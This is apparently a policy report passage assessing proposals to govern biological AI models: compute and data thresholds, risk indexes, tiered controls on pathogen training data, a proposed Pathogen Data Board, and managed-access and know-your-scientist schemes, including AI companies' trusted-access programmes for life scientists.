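| Evo 2, large version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 times above | 45 times below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from China | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 6 times above | about 170 times below |
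| Evo 2, small version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | almost exactly on the line | about 1,000 times below |

The figures for the Chinese model come from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, and the figures for the small Evo 2 come from a researcher's blog post, *Evo 2*. The total for the small version is 1.008 × 10²³, so whether the 2023 order would have covered it depends on how someone rounds the number of parameters.

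Bloomfield and colleagues offered their threshold only as an example, and a legislature could choose a lower one, but it would still miss some important models. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's computing power at about 150 times that of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. That would place AlphaFold, one of the most useful biological models anyone has built, near 1.5 × 10²², below even the 2023 threshold. To include it, the government would have to set the threshold so low that it also covered many models of no concern.

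Waiting for models to reach the threshold may not work either. In January 2024, Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train biological sequence models had grown eight to ten times a year. At that rate, a successor to Evo 2 would have passed 10²⁶ in less than two years. But in 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that growth had slowed after 2021. The largest known figures in the 2026 database are still around 10²⁴. Epoch AI now thinks that the supply and quality of data limit biological models more than computing power does, and that computing power may matter even less for misuse.

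A developer can also start from someone else's model. About one in five models in the 2026 database is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, trained further on a smaller set of data. This usually takes far less computing power than the original training. Within weeks of the release of the first Evo model, other scientists had fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans, which its developers had deliberately left out. The viruses were harmless, but Bloomfield and colleagues cite the case as a reason for oversight to account for later fine-tuning.

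Training compute is a reasonable signal that a model deserves a closer look, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it without knowing any biology. But it is a poor measure of danger, since two models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different abilities if one has learned from data on human viruses and the other hasn't.

The sensitive-data rule comes closer to the source of the danger and would have to catch most of the dangerous models, but it is also the vaguer of the two. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say how much computing power would be enough or which datasets would count. And because the rule covers only data that are "not widely accessible", a developer could avoid it by training on hazardous data already published by someone else. This exemption makes some sense because anyone else could train on the same data,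 but gathering scattered public datasets and building a good model from them takes skill, and publishing the weights would spare an attacker that work.

### Ranking tools by risk

Regulators could instead judge a tool by what it can do. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, took this approach in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. They defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design (designing viruses that carry genes into cells) and predicting pathogens' properties. They searched for tools in each category and shortlisted the most advanced. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) gives the total as 1,131 tools, compared with 1,107 in the review by Chan and colleagues.

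The assessors scored 57 of these tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities, their maturity and how easily someone could get them, then combined the results. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they put 13 tools in the red group, meaning high concern. Another 15 were amber and needed individual follow-up, while the remaining 29, just over half, required no immediate action. The finding that 61.5% of the most worrying tools were fully open-source therefore refers to eight of the 13 red tools. This shows that some tools of high concern are openly available, but the sample is too small to support a precise estimate for the whole field.

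This approach partly resembles Halstead's 2024 recommendation that governments regularly review the published literature for evidence of dangerous capabilities. Such a review is inexpensive and creates no new hazards. A small specialised tool would also count as a serious concern if its abilities justified that, however little computing power went into it.

But a review of published work usually comes after a tool's release, when it is too late for a red score to keep the weights private. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues also point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalist tools the assessors examined. Publishing the names would show attackers which tools to look for, but without them outside scientists cannot check the scores. Unlike a count of operations, which is simple arithmetic, any score for a category of tool involves judgements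 about misuse that experts may dispute.

RAND is now turning the index into a continuously updated observatory, with summaries on a public website and more detailed assessments for trusted government users. A planned calculator would estimate a model's risk and suggest safeguards, based on the model characteristics and release plans that developers enter. RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate. Developers could still use the calculator before release, which would fix the index's main weakness. A government could also require an independent evaluation when the calculator gave a high score, but it would need a way to check that developers had answered honestly.

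### A university laboratory about to publish

A university group could train a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of viral sequences from public databases, and neither rule would apply. The training would take about 9 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/11,000 of the suggested threshold, and none of the data would be secret. The group could upload the weights the day it finished training, and any risk assessment before then would be voluntary and done by the group itself.

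Some academics already assess the risks of their own models. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model of viral genomes, reports that its developers considered the ethical implications and thought the biosecurity risk was low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. That reason is sensible, but it concerns only the training data, and the developers had an interest in publishing. An independent evaluator would also test what the model could do, including after someone had trained it further.

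If the group added its own unpublished measurements of how changes to a human virus affect its spread, the sensitive-data rule would probably apply, and the agency would have to test the model before the group could release it. The delay could set back a doctoral student whose paper depended on the model, especially if a rival group abroad faced no such rule. Bloomfield and colleagues call for a fast review but set no deadline. Trump and colleagues expect biological risk assessments to take weeks or months.

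If the model failed the evaluation, the agency could require the group to offer it through an API instead. A large company already has the staff and servers to do this, but a university laboratory may not, so this seemingly moderate restriction could mean that nobody outside the group ever used the model. Public money for a shared hosting service would help, but other researchers would still lose the freedom to adapt the model. For example, Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that since the release of Evo 2, an outside team has built a related model that accounts for how DNA folds inside the cell and runs around 500 times faster.

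Keeping the weights private might also achieve less than the agency hoped. The group would normally publish a paper describing its methods and might also release its training data, as the developers of 46% of the models in the 2026 database had done. Someone else could then try to rebuild the model, which is becoming easier, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If a model had a real capability of concern, the agency would probably have to restrict the sensitive data too.

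The scheme therefore seems most useful in the fairly few cases where a group has scarce, hazardous data and has not yet published them. For models trained on such data, a few weeks' delay for an independent evaluation is reasonable. Applying the same process to every academic model of viruses would burden a great deal of harmless work and require far more evaluators.

### Adoption so far

Bloomfield's proposal does not seem to have become law anywhere. The 2023 executive order covered the most similar models, but it required only reports. An order of June 2026, which succeeds it in some respects, asks developers to give the US government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before release, but this is voluntary and concerns cybersecurity. In July 2026 Trump and colleagues were still recommending pilot projects for biology, which suggests that nobody was yet running a compulsory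 scheme.

They also argue that 30 days is the wrong kind of limit for biology, because a delay is worthwhile only if people use it to reduce the danger, for instance by updating the screening of DNA orders or checking that a diagnostic test still works. They would end the delay when that work was complete, or when someone with the authority to decide had explained in writing why the release could go ahead. This would be a useful addition to the scheme proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues, who concentrate on whether a model should face restrictions. But without a final deadline, a slow agency could hold up a harmless model indefinitely.

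Halstead judged in 2024 that the EU's AI Act did not cover specialised biological tools, and that its exemption for scientific research might protect them even if it did. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Evo 2's training took between a fifth and a quarter of that number, so the presumption would not apply to it even if regulators accepted the view that it is a general-purpose model. Halstead found no binding requirements for biological tools in the United Kingdom at the time, although the government's AI Safety Institute was supporting research on their risks.

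## Controls on the pathogen data used to train models

The sensitive-data rule in the 2024 proposal did not specify which datasets would count as sensitive. Bloomfield returned to that question in two papers in February 2026. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a four-page *Science* Policy Forum written with Black, Crook and others, makes the case. Its companion, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, gives more detail on the data, the security tools and the institutions. Both papers propose keeping most biological data open and sorting the rest into tiers called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter controls on data that could do more to give a model a capability of concern.

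### Why start with the data

The proposal rests on the claims that a model's abilities depend on its training data and that the most worrying data are scarce. AlphaFold illustrates the first claim. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), says AlphaFold needed the structures of roughly 150,000 proteins before it could predict those of hundreds of millions. The second claim applies mainly to functional data, which are costly to produce.

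Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, an author of both papers, gave another reason in *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview. Pannu thinks it would be very hard to secure biological AI models themselves without losing the benefits of academics' open sharing. If the most hazardous data were controlled, developers could keep publishing weights with less worry about what others might add to them.

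Pannu mainly wants to stop small groups and individuals. A pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state, which would have to vaccinate its own population secretly. People with fewer resources depend more on what they can easily find, and they can often download data anonymously. Pannu therefore expects even minor barriers to help.

The scarcity may not last. Laboratory robots could make functional data much cheaper to produce, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that AI companies increasingly train on synthetic data, which a model generates to resemble real measurements. Either trend would weaken the case that data is the best point of control.

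### The five levels

The companion paper defines each level by what a model could learn from the data:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who gets access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi, whose cells have a nucleus) | Registered users | Access logs, download limits, checks for unusual activity |
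| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they can infect | Users with a verified identity | The above, plus physical security keys and hidden markers for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines | Users with approval for a particular purpose | The above, plus a secure research environment |
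| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance | The above, plus the strictest identity checks and a full record of where data came from |

The name echoes the biosafety levels that laboratories use, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, but the numbers don't correspond, so a BDL-3 dataset need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory. All the restricted levels concern viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins would stay open. This fits the priority Pannu and colleagues gave to pandemics over hazards that don't spread.

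Data about a single virus can fall into several levels. Its genome would normally be at BDL-1, measurements of how easily it spreads at BDL-3, and measurements of a variant that spreads more easily than the natural virus at BDL-4.

When asked in the interview whether BDL-0 would contain 99% of biological data, Pannu called that "a pretty good guess" but said there were no figures to base it on. BDL-3 and BDL-4 might affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer, some of which probably limit access to their data already. Nobody has a full count, and private companies' work is especially hard to track.

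The share of data that stays open is also an imperfect measure of the burden the controls impose. Virus genomes are a small part of all biological data, but public-health laboratories around the world use them to track outbreaks. BDL-1 could therefore inconvenience far more people than the two highest levels, even though its controls are much lighter.

The two papers differ mainly in who would make the decisions. The Policy Forum proposes that governments set up panels of experts from different fields. The companion paper asks the US Congress to create one independent body, a Pathogen Data Board, and describes its duties. The Policy Forum also suggests that the panels could lift restrictions when an outbreak makes rapid sharing important, while the companion paper says that policymakers should remove restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

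### What happened when developers left out viral data

Two developers have tested whether leaving out data limits what a model can do. EvolutionaryScale, a US company, trained two versions of its protein design model ESM3, one on all the data it had chosen and the other on a filtered set without viral proteins. The filtered version did noticeably worse on tasks that involve viruses. Because the company could compare the two versions on the same tasks, this is fairly direct evidence that the missing data mattered.

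Evo 2's developers left the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. The finished model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, described its performance on such tasks as "effectively random", though it still did well in other areas. The team did not train a second version with the missing genomes, so it couldn't tell how much of this difference came from leaving them out. Human viruses may also be harder to predict.

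Later training on the kind of data that was left out can restore some of the lost ability, so the two papers propose controlling the data rather than relying on developers to exclude it.

These results support the first claim better than the second. Both developers left out sequences or similar basic data, which mostly belong at BDL-1. Neither tested the effect of adding or withholding functional data, the main concern of BDL-3 and BDL-4. The companion paper acknowledges that it assumes functional data are especially important. It argues that cells and organisms are so complex that a genome alone is a poor guide to how a virus will behave. That is plausible, but the strictest controls would apply to data that nobody has tested in the same way, since the best evidence concerns data that are already plentiful.

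A better test would be to train several otherwise identical models, each with a different type of data missing, and compare them on harmless tasks. The companion paper calls for this sort of work and describes its levels as preliminary. A government could pay for the tests before settling the details of the higher levels.

### Bringing the code to the data

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved people can analyse the data without downloading them. For example, a vaccine group that wanted to predict which variants of a virus will escape current vaccines would explain its purpose, sign an agreement and send its code to the environment. The code would run there, and a reviewer would check the results before they left the system.

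Health researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY, a platform set up in 2020, lets them study patients' records in England without seeing the private data. Similar systems exist in Wales and the United States. These systems generally follow five principles: safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. For pathogen data, the companion paper proposes keeping the privacy checks and adding biosecurity ones. Reviewers would also look for dangerous sequences or instructions in the results, and users might need biosecurity training.

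A trained model is a difficult output to control because its weights retain much of what it learned from the data. Under the companion paper's proposal, users could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. They might be able to export other models after a safety evaluation. A university group that trained a model on BDL-4 data could still publish its findings but could not post the model online, and others could use it only through managed access.

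The health platforms show that many people can do useful research on data they never hold. But these platforms aren't used to train large AI models, which takes far more computing power. The companion paper acknowledges that secure systems with enough computing power would be expensive. It asks Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with user fees to help cover its running costs. Pannu would rather have universities and large research collaborations run the secure systems to government standards, because many scientists have been unhappy with government-run ones.

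Some of the proposed security measures also need more work. Software that flags unusual behaviour will raise false alarms about honest users unless it has an accurate model of normal research. Systems that recognise people by how they type need months of observation first. Scientists may resent such close monitoring, including the facial recognition that the companion paper lists for BDL-4.

A draft NIH policy on a different kind of data illustrates some of the practical problems. It would put more NIH-funded research data under controlled access. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected that existing repositories could not support the extra studies, and asked for tiers that reflect the likelihood and severity of harm. The BDL proposal already has tiers, but it would also need new infrastructure.

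A secure platform that brought pathogen data together in a standard form could also save vaccine researchers a good deal of work. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,700 biological databases as of 2019, with different formats and access rules. Whether researchers welcomed the platform would probably depend on how long they had to wait for approval.

### The Pathogen Data Board

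The companion paper proposes that Congress create an independent board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules for newly produced pathogen data and revise them regularly. Before starting an experiment, the lead scientist would use a simple tool to work out which level the results would fall into. A local or regional committee would check the answer by a fixed deadline, and the board, or a group it chose, would review the most worrying kinds of experiment.

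Each part of this design responds to a complaint about earlier rules, the first being that they are vague. Under US policy on dual-use research, scientists have had to judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", and people can honestly disagree about that. The board's rules would instead state which virus families, traits and amounts of data are covered. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from a society of environmental journalists, reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the wording of the policy released in July 2026 could confuse matters.

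The companion paper's definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 still require guesswork, because they all depend on what a model might be "reasonably anticipated" to learn. Under the paper's proposal, the board would turn these definitions into objective rules, which would be the hardest part of its job. Rules that name virus families are easy to apply but could miss an unfamiliar virus, while rules based on what a model might learn would cover that virus but bring back the guesswork.

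The second complaint is that NIH has often overseen research it also funds, and has delegated much of that oversight to committees at the institutions doing the research. The companion paper calls for a neutral arbiter that is not hostile to scientists or dependent on their funders. Its scheme would still leave most routine reviews to institutional or regional committees. The board's rules and the right of appeal would limit the committees' discretion, but some committees would be judging their own colleagues.

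The proposal would also guarantee scientists a decision by a set date and let them appeal to an independent body. This addresses a third problem, which already exists at the NIH committees that control access to some human genetic data. The committees can take months to consider a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and there is hardly any way to challenge them. The paper doesn't specify how long reviewers would have or what would happen if they missed the deadline. Automatic approval would protect researchers from delay, but it could release dangerous data when an office is short of staff.

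Finally, the rules would close the gap in the existing US rules by covering everyone, including private companies with no federal grant. This matters for AI in particular because, as Trump and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot easily judge what a model can do if its developer trained it on data they cannot see. The companion paper concentrates on who may get data from someone else, though, so it is less clear what would change for a company that made hazardous data for its own models and never shared the data.

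The companion paper suggests that NIH could issue a first version of the rules if Congress is slow to act. NIH would again both fund and oversee the work, and private companies would again be exempt. The paper admits that an NIH-only system is undesirable, but it would still be a useful start if most of the relevant work receives public money. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) adds that most data at the higher levels come from the United States.

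### The first weeks of COVID-19

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, considered how the system would have worked at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A researcher in China published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020 without asking the government's permission. Within weeks, scientists around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March.

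In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner argues that much of this early work would have belonged at BDL-3 or even BDL-4. An expert panel could have lifted the restrictions, but it would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and it might not even have met by then. Turner admires the proposal and presents this as a problem of implementation, but it is a serious one because open data help most when the virus is most dangerous.

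The companion paper's version of the exemption would be somewhat quicker because policymakers would not have to weigh each dataset, but someone would still have to decide that the outbreak was "significant and ongoing". That was far from obvious in the second week of January 2020.

An exemption for data on the virus causing the current outbreak might also fail to cover background research on related viruses. Pannu says in the interview that scientists could design COVID-19 vaccines so quickly because years of research on the first SARS virus had shown that the spike protein was important. That older virus was not causing an outbreak in January 2020. The proposal would not have restricted the SARS research, which already existed, but it could restrict equivalent research before a future pandemic.

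A short delay might not have been disastrous. Pannu notes that designing the vaccine on a computer took little time compared with the clinical trials, regulatory review and worldwide distribution. But those steps had to wait for a design, so a week's delay in designing the vaccine could easily have delayed its distribution by a week.

Giving approved vaccine and diagnostic researchers standing access to data on whole virus families would help, because they could begin work without waiting for an emergency decision. It would also help if the restrictions on a new human virus lapsed automatically after a specified event, such as an emergency declaration by WHO, unless the board voted to keep them. An automatic lapse would make delay less likely, but it would sometimes release data about an outbreak that turned out to be small, and the board could not recall the data afterward.

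### Data already public, and models that generalise

The proposal applies only to new data. Data already online would stay there, and someone could use it to retrain a model whose developers had excluded it. Pannu acknowledged this problem in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026). Withdrawing old data would probably do little good, because people already have copies, and it would cut off researchers who use the data legitimately.

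The value of these controls depends on the data level. Public archives already hold so many virus genomes that restricting new ones would add little protection in most cases, and it could do harm. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports WHO's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking drug resistance. The case for restricting detailed functional data on the most dangerous variants is much stronger, since few laboratories produce such data and few others need it. If governments adopted only part of the proposal, they should start with BDL-3 and BDL-4, and could leave BDL-1 until there was better evidence.

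More fundamentally, models may not need functional data at all. The companion paper mentions several models that predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and the bacteriophages that King and colleagues made with Evo and Evo 2 suggest that models can do a lot with sequence data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* also cites experts who doubt that leaving out pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous capabilities, since design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. If a model can learn general rules from the sequences of harmless organisms and apply them to harmful ones, restricting access to a few functional datasets will achieve little.

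The results from ESM3 and Evo 2 are evidence against the strongest form of this objection. Both models were trained on enormous amounts of other biological data and still could not make up for the missing viral data. Future models may do better, and the companion paper accepts that the levels would have to be revised if models learned to generalise well enough from sequences. For now, the controls seem more likely to delay dangerous capabilities than to prevent them permanently. The regular tests of data types that the paper asks for would show when the controls had stopped working.

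Leaving data out also weakens useful models. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the most competitive AI systems start from enormous volumes of general data, and that exclusions can remove large amounts of data. A model trained without data on human viruses is safer to publish but less useful for designing a vaccine. Secure research environments are supposed to solve this problem by letting approved scientists train models on the missing data, so the proposal would be much less attractive without the money to build them.

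### Response so far

Scientists had already discussed data controls at a February 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where one group argued over how to balance open science against the risk of misuse. The meeting led to 27 statements, called "entreaties", each supported by at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The entreaty on AI suggested, among other things, tiered "data access levels". According to the companion paper, more than 100 researchers at the meeting endorsed data controls.

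Axios overstated these researchers' support when it described them as having endorsed the new framework. They backed a general statement months before the BDL papers came out, and Rice University's account describes the statement's levels as a way to rank AI models by risk. The abstract of the statement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, also warns that many of the safeguards under discussion still need to be developed or properly evaluated. The endorsement shows a good deal of support among scientists for tiered access, but not agreement on the framework's five levels.

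No government or major funder appears to have adopted the BDLs. Chan and colleagues still described them as a proposal in September 2026. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the United States had no federal framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data. NIH's new draft biosafety policy would not create one, because it covers laboratory work with hazards such as microbes, modified cells and toxins, according to NIH's summary (2026).

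Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a system much like the BDLs, with national risk tiers, faster access for accredited researchers and a central office to set standards and manage data. They would build on NIH's database of human genetic data, which requires a committee's approval for sensitive datasets and restricts the most sensitive to use in the cloud. The companion paper criticises delays in this sort of NIH process, so copying it without deadlines and appeals would repeat the problem. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose which categories of biological data they trained on.

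In January 2025 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on certain high-end laboratory instruments, partly because other countries could use them to produce biological datasets. This suggests that officials accept the link between data and capability, though the measure concerns foreign rivals and does not restrict what American laboratories may post online.

Other policies promote wider use of data. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. In June 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation to make biological data a strategic national resource. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional commission, supports the idea and argues in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* that such data are especially important for realizing AI's potential. Judd (2026),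 in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, likewise proposes managed access to American biological data, largely because researchers have trouble combining data from separate collections.

These plans need not conflict with the BDLs. A government that is already collecting and standardising data could add a risk level to each dataset at little extra cost, and much more easily before the data spread. Funders could also act without waiting for a law. Some have joined the Bio Funders Compact, a public commitment to review biosecurity risks before paying for research (National Academies, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, 2025). The compact is older than the BDL proposal, but its members could ask applicants which level their data would fall into and include the cost of secure storage in the grant.

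## Restricting who may use biological AI tools

Under managed access, the developer of a biological AI tool or a platform hosting it decides who may use it, setting stricter criteria for riskier tools. The secure research environments proposed for pathogen data similarly depend on deciding which scientists to let in.

Managed access differs from refusing certain requests, where everyone gets the same tool and the developer blocks particular uses. For instance, when someone asks Claude Fable 5 a virology question, a classifier (a smaller AI system that checks requests) diverts the question to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Managed access also differs from withholding a tool altogether. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a US national laboratory that built a detailed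 model of how epidemics would spread through the American population. Only the laboratory's team runs the model. Federal agencies request a scenario and get a briefing on the results.

Requests for harmful and harmless biology can look identical. Anthropic points out that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. A classifier that evaluates only the request must either block the vaccine researcher or allow anyone who can pass for one. Under managed access, the developer also knows something about who is asking.

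### The NTI framework

NTI published Carter and Butchello's framework in January 2026. They had interviewed people behind six projects that had tried or considered managed access, then consulted 15 more experts and held a workshop. The framework is voluntary, and they expect developers to adapt it.

The risk from a tool depends partly on how much of it the user receives. A download escapes the developer's control, and even the code and training data are enough to build an equivalent model, if the user can afford the computing power. With an API, the host keeps the model and can spot unusual behaviour by something as simple as counting queries. Carter and Butchello therefore ask for lighter checks on API users than on people who download the same tool:

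| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A large DNA or protein model that covers many forms of life but has no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
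| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on variants | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user would need little more than a working email address or phone number and a connection to an institution or group with a proper interest in such tools. Users who must also give a reason for access would face a stricter identity check, such as a video call or a government document, and would have to show that they belong to the scientific community, for example through publications. To check a specific project, the host could look at grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Synthesis providers often ask for more than this before filling their riskiest orders.

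Licences would extend the rules to people who get the tool second-hand. Someone who downloads a level 2 model could share it only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and nobody could pass on a level 3 or 4 model.

Developers would usually choose the level themselves. They would first assess how someone could misuse that type of tool, using the categories from the Global Risk Index. They would then consider a higher level if the model had been trained on new experimental data, could produce working designs very unlike those in nature, or applied to a wide range of organisms.

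Developers assign levels to their own tools, and a high level makes a tool harder to publish. A tool's proper level can also rise after its release. Evo 2 roughly fitted the level 2 example when it came out. King and colleagues later produced working phage genomes, and Carter and Butchello treat successful tests of novel designs as a reason to consider a higher level. By the time of those results, anyone could download the weights. When a tool's level is in doubt, it would be safer to offer it through an API first and release the weights later.

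The interviews for the six case studies show some of the work involved in restricting access, but could not establish whether any of the restrictions had prevented misuse. One small organisation holds data and software from a study of DNA screening, and expects to spend staff time on every applicant and money on lawyers. A foundation that shares training datasets uses passwords and API keys, mainly so that contributors can publish first, and has mostly dealt with people it already knew. A national laboratory working on biodefence lets outsiders use its combined AI and laboratory systems only on site and under supervision. An international vaccine collaboration and a funder of biological models were still working out their rules. Many of these groups had judged risk case by case because there is no standard method.

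### Checking people as well as content

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) borrows its scheme from banking. To prevent money laundering, "know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to verify their customers' identities and refuse anyone on a sanctions list. Banks also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns.

Feldman and colleagues base their scheme on the premise that checking people works better than checking content. Software that compares a designed sequence with known pathogens can miss a design that resembles none of them, and no current method reliably predicts whether a new sequence would be harmful. They therefore want the host of a tool to decide whether it trusts the user, under a three-tier system.

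In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and role and vouches for their purpose. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts. For riskier tools, it can set extra requirements for institutions, such as having a biosafety committee. It also rejects anyone on government exclusion lists or convicted under biological weapons laws.

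The second tier is output screening. Software compares the model's output with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and a person reviews anything it flags. A scientist developing an influenza vaccine might well generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, so the reviewer would let the work continue. The same output from someone who had claimed to study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, would lead to a closer investigation.

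The third tier covers behaviour over time, such as repeated flags or use that doesn't match the stated research, even if no single event is alarming. Only a person could suspend an account.

A user who broke the rules would lose access, and an institution that kept vouching for such users could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share their lists of banned users so that someone banned from one platform couldn't move to another.

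The second tier still checks content, using the same kind of sequence comparison that Feldman and colleagues consider inadequate. The host uses what it knows about the person to interpret content that would otherwise be ambiguous. This is a more modest and more believable claim than the premise that checks on people can replace checks on content, though they cite no experiment that compares the two approaches.

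The comparison with banks best supports the idea that honest users can live with checks, since payment systems handle enormous volumes despite them. It doesn't show how many criminals the checks catch. Banks also check customers because the law requires it, whereas Feldman and colleagues want hosts to start voluntarily through their terms of service. A strict host might therefore lose customers to a lax one. The shared exclusion list would reduce that risk, but it would also make mistakes more serious, since a scientist wrongly listed by one host could lose access to most of the tools in the field. The proposal leaves appeals to each host.

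Feldman and colleagues propose that the user's institution do much of the vetting, whereas Carter and Butchello leave it to the developer or platform. A small academic developer with no staff to read applications might prefer institutional vetting, but universities might not, since they would have to do the work and take any blame.

### How AI companies restrict access

OpenAI and Anthropic already run managed access for life scientists, and their programmes combine elements of both proposals.

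OpenAI runs separate access programmes for its mainline models and for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. For the mainline models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. Approved uses may include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching. GPT-Rosalind was at first open only to qualified business customers in the United States, but since September 2026 eligible organisations anywhere can apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). It now has two tiers, Discovery for everyday scientific work and Research for frontier biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

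Comparing two of Anthropic's models makes it easier to see what organisations gain from approval. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, while only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The safeguards make little difference on a general test of scientific tasks, where Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. They do affect protein design, but Anthropic lists a score for that only for Mythos.

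| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mainline models | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | Approved biology work on mainline models | Customers oversee their own users and report suspected misuse within 24 hours |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business agreement, academic labs at US universities | An earlier Rosalind model with its own safeguards | Stricter than for Research |
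| OpenAI, Rosalind Research | The same, subject to a separate review | Models for frontier biology, with the newest limited to some approved organisations | Less strict than for Discovery |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | For Mythos models, Anthropic by default keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring |

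Approval usually belongs to an organisation or a laboratory. OpenAI warns that one lab's approval does not cover everyone with an email address at the same university, and GPT-Rosalind's customers may not offer the model to outsiders through their own products. The terms for the mainline models also ask customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. So OpenAI relies on institutions to police their own staff, much as Feldman and colleagues suggest.

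The companies don't disclose on their programme pages how many applicants they have rejected or how many accounts they have suspended. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how strict the vetting is or how often it turns away legitimate scientists.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 has tiered access too. Carter and Butchello report that anyone can use a version of it online, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation may download the weights. Commercial developers often adopt such tiers to protect their property as well as to prevent misuse. A rule that protects property does not necessarily prevent misuse, since a user with a non-commercial affiliation could still be dangerous.

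### A capable researcher with no institution

Under the NTI framework, a virologist who left a university to work alone on free software for choosing vaccine targets could still qualify for most kinds of access to biological AI tools. The virologist could use tools at the two lowest levels through an API without any checks, and could qualify for API access to level 3 tools by taking part in a relevant scientific group. Past publications would help with the next set of checks, and a host could accept a reasonable explanation if the other evidence fell short. Only level 4 downloads would probably be out of reach, because the virologist would have no grant or institution to back the project.

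Under the KYC scheme, the virologist would need a sponsoring institution to vet the project and take responsibility for any misuse. Feldman and colleagues regard a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. It might be, but a cautious university lawyer could also turn down an excellent scientist who brings the university no benefit.

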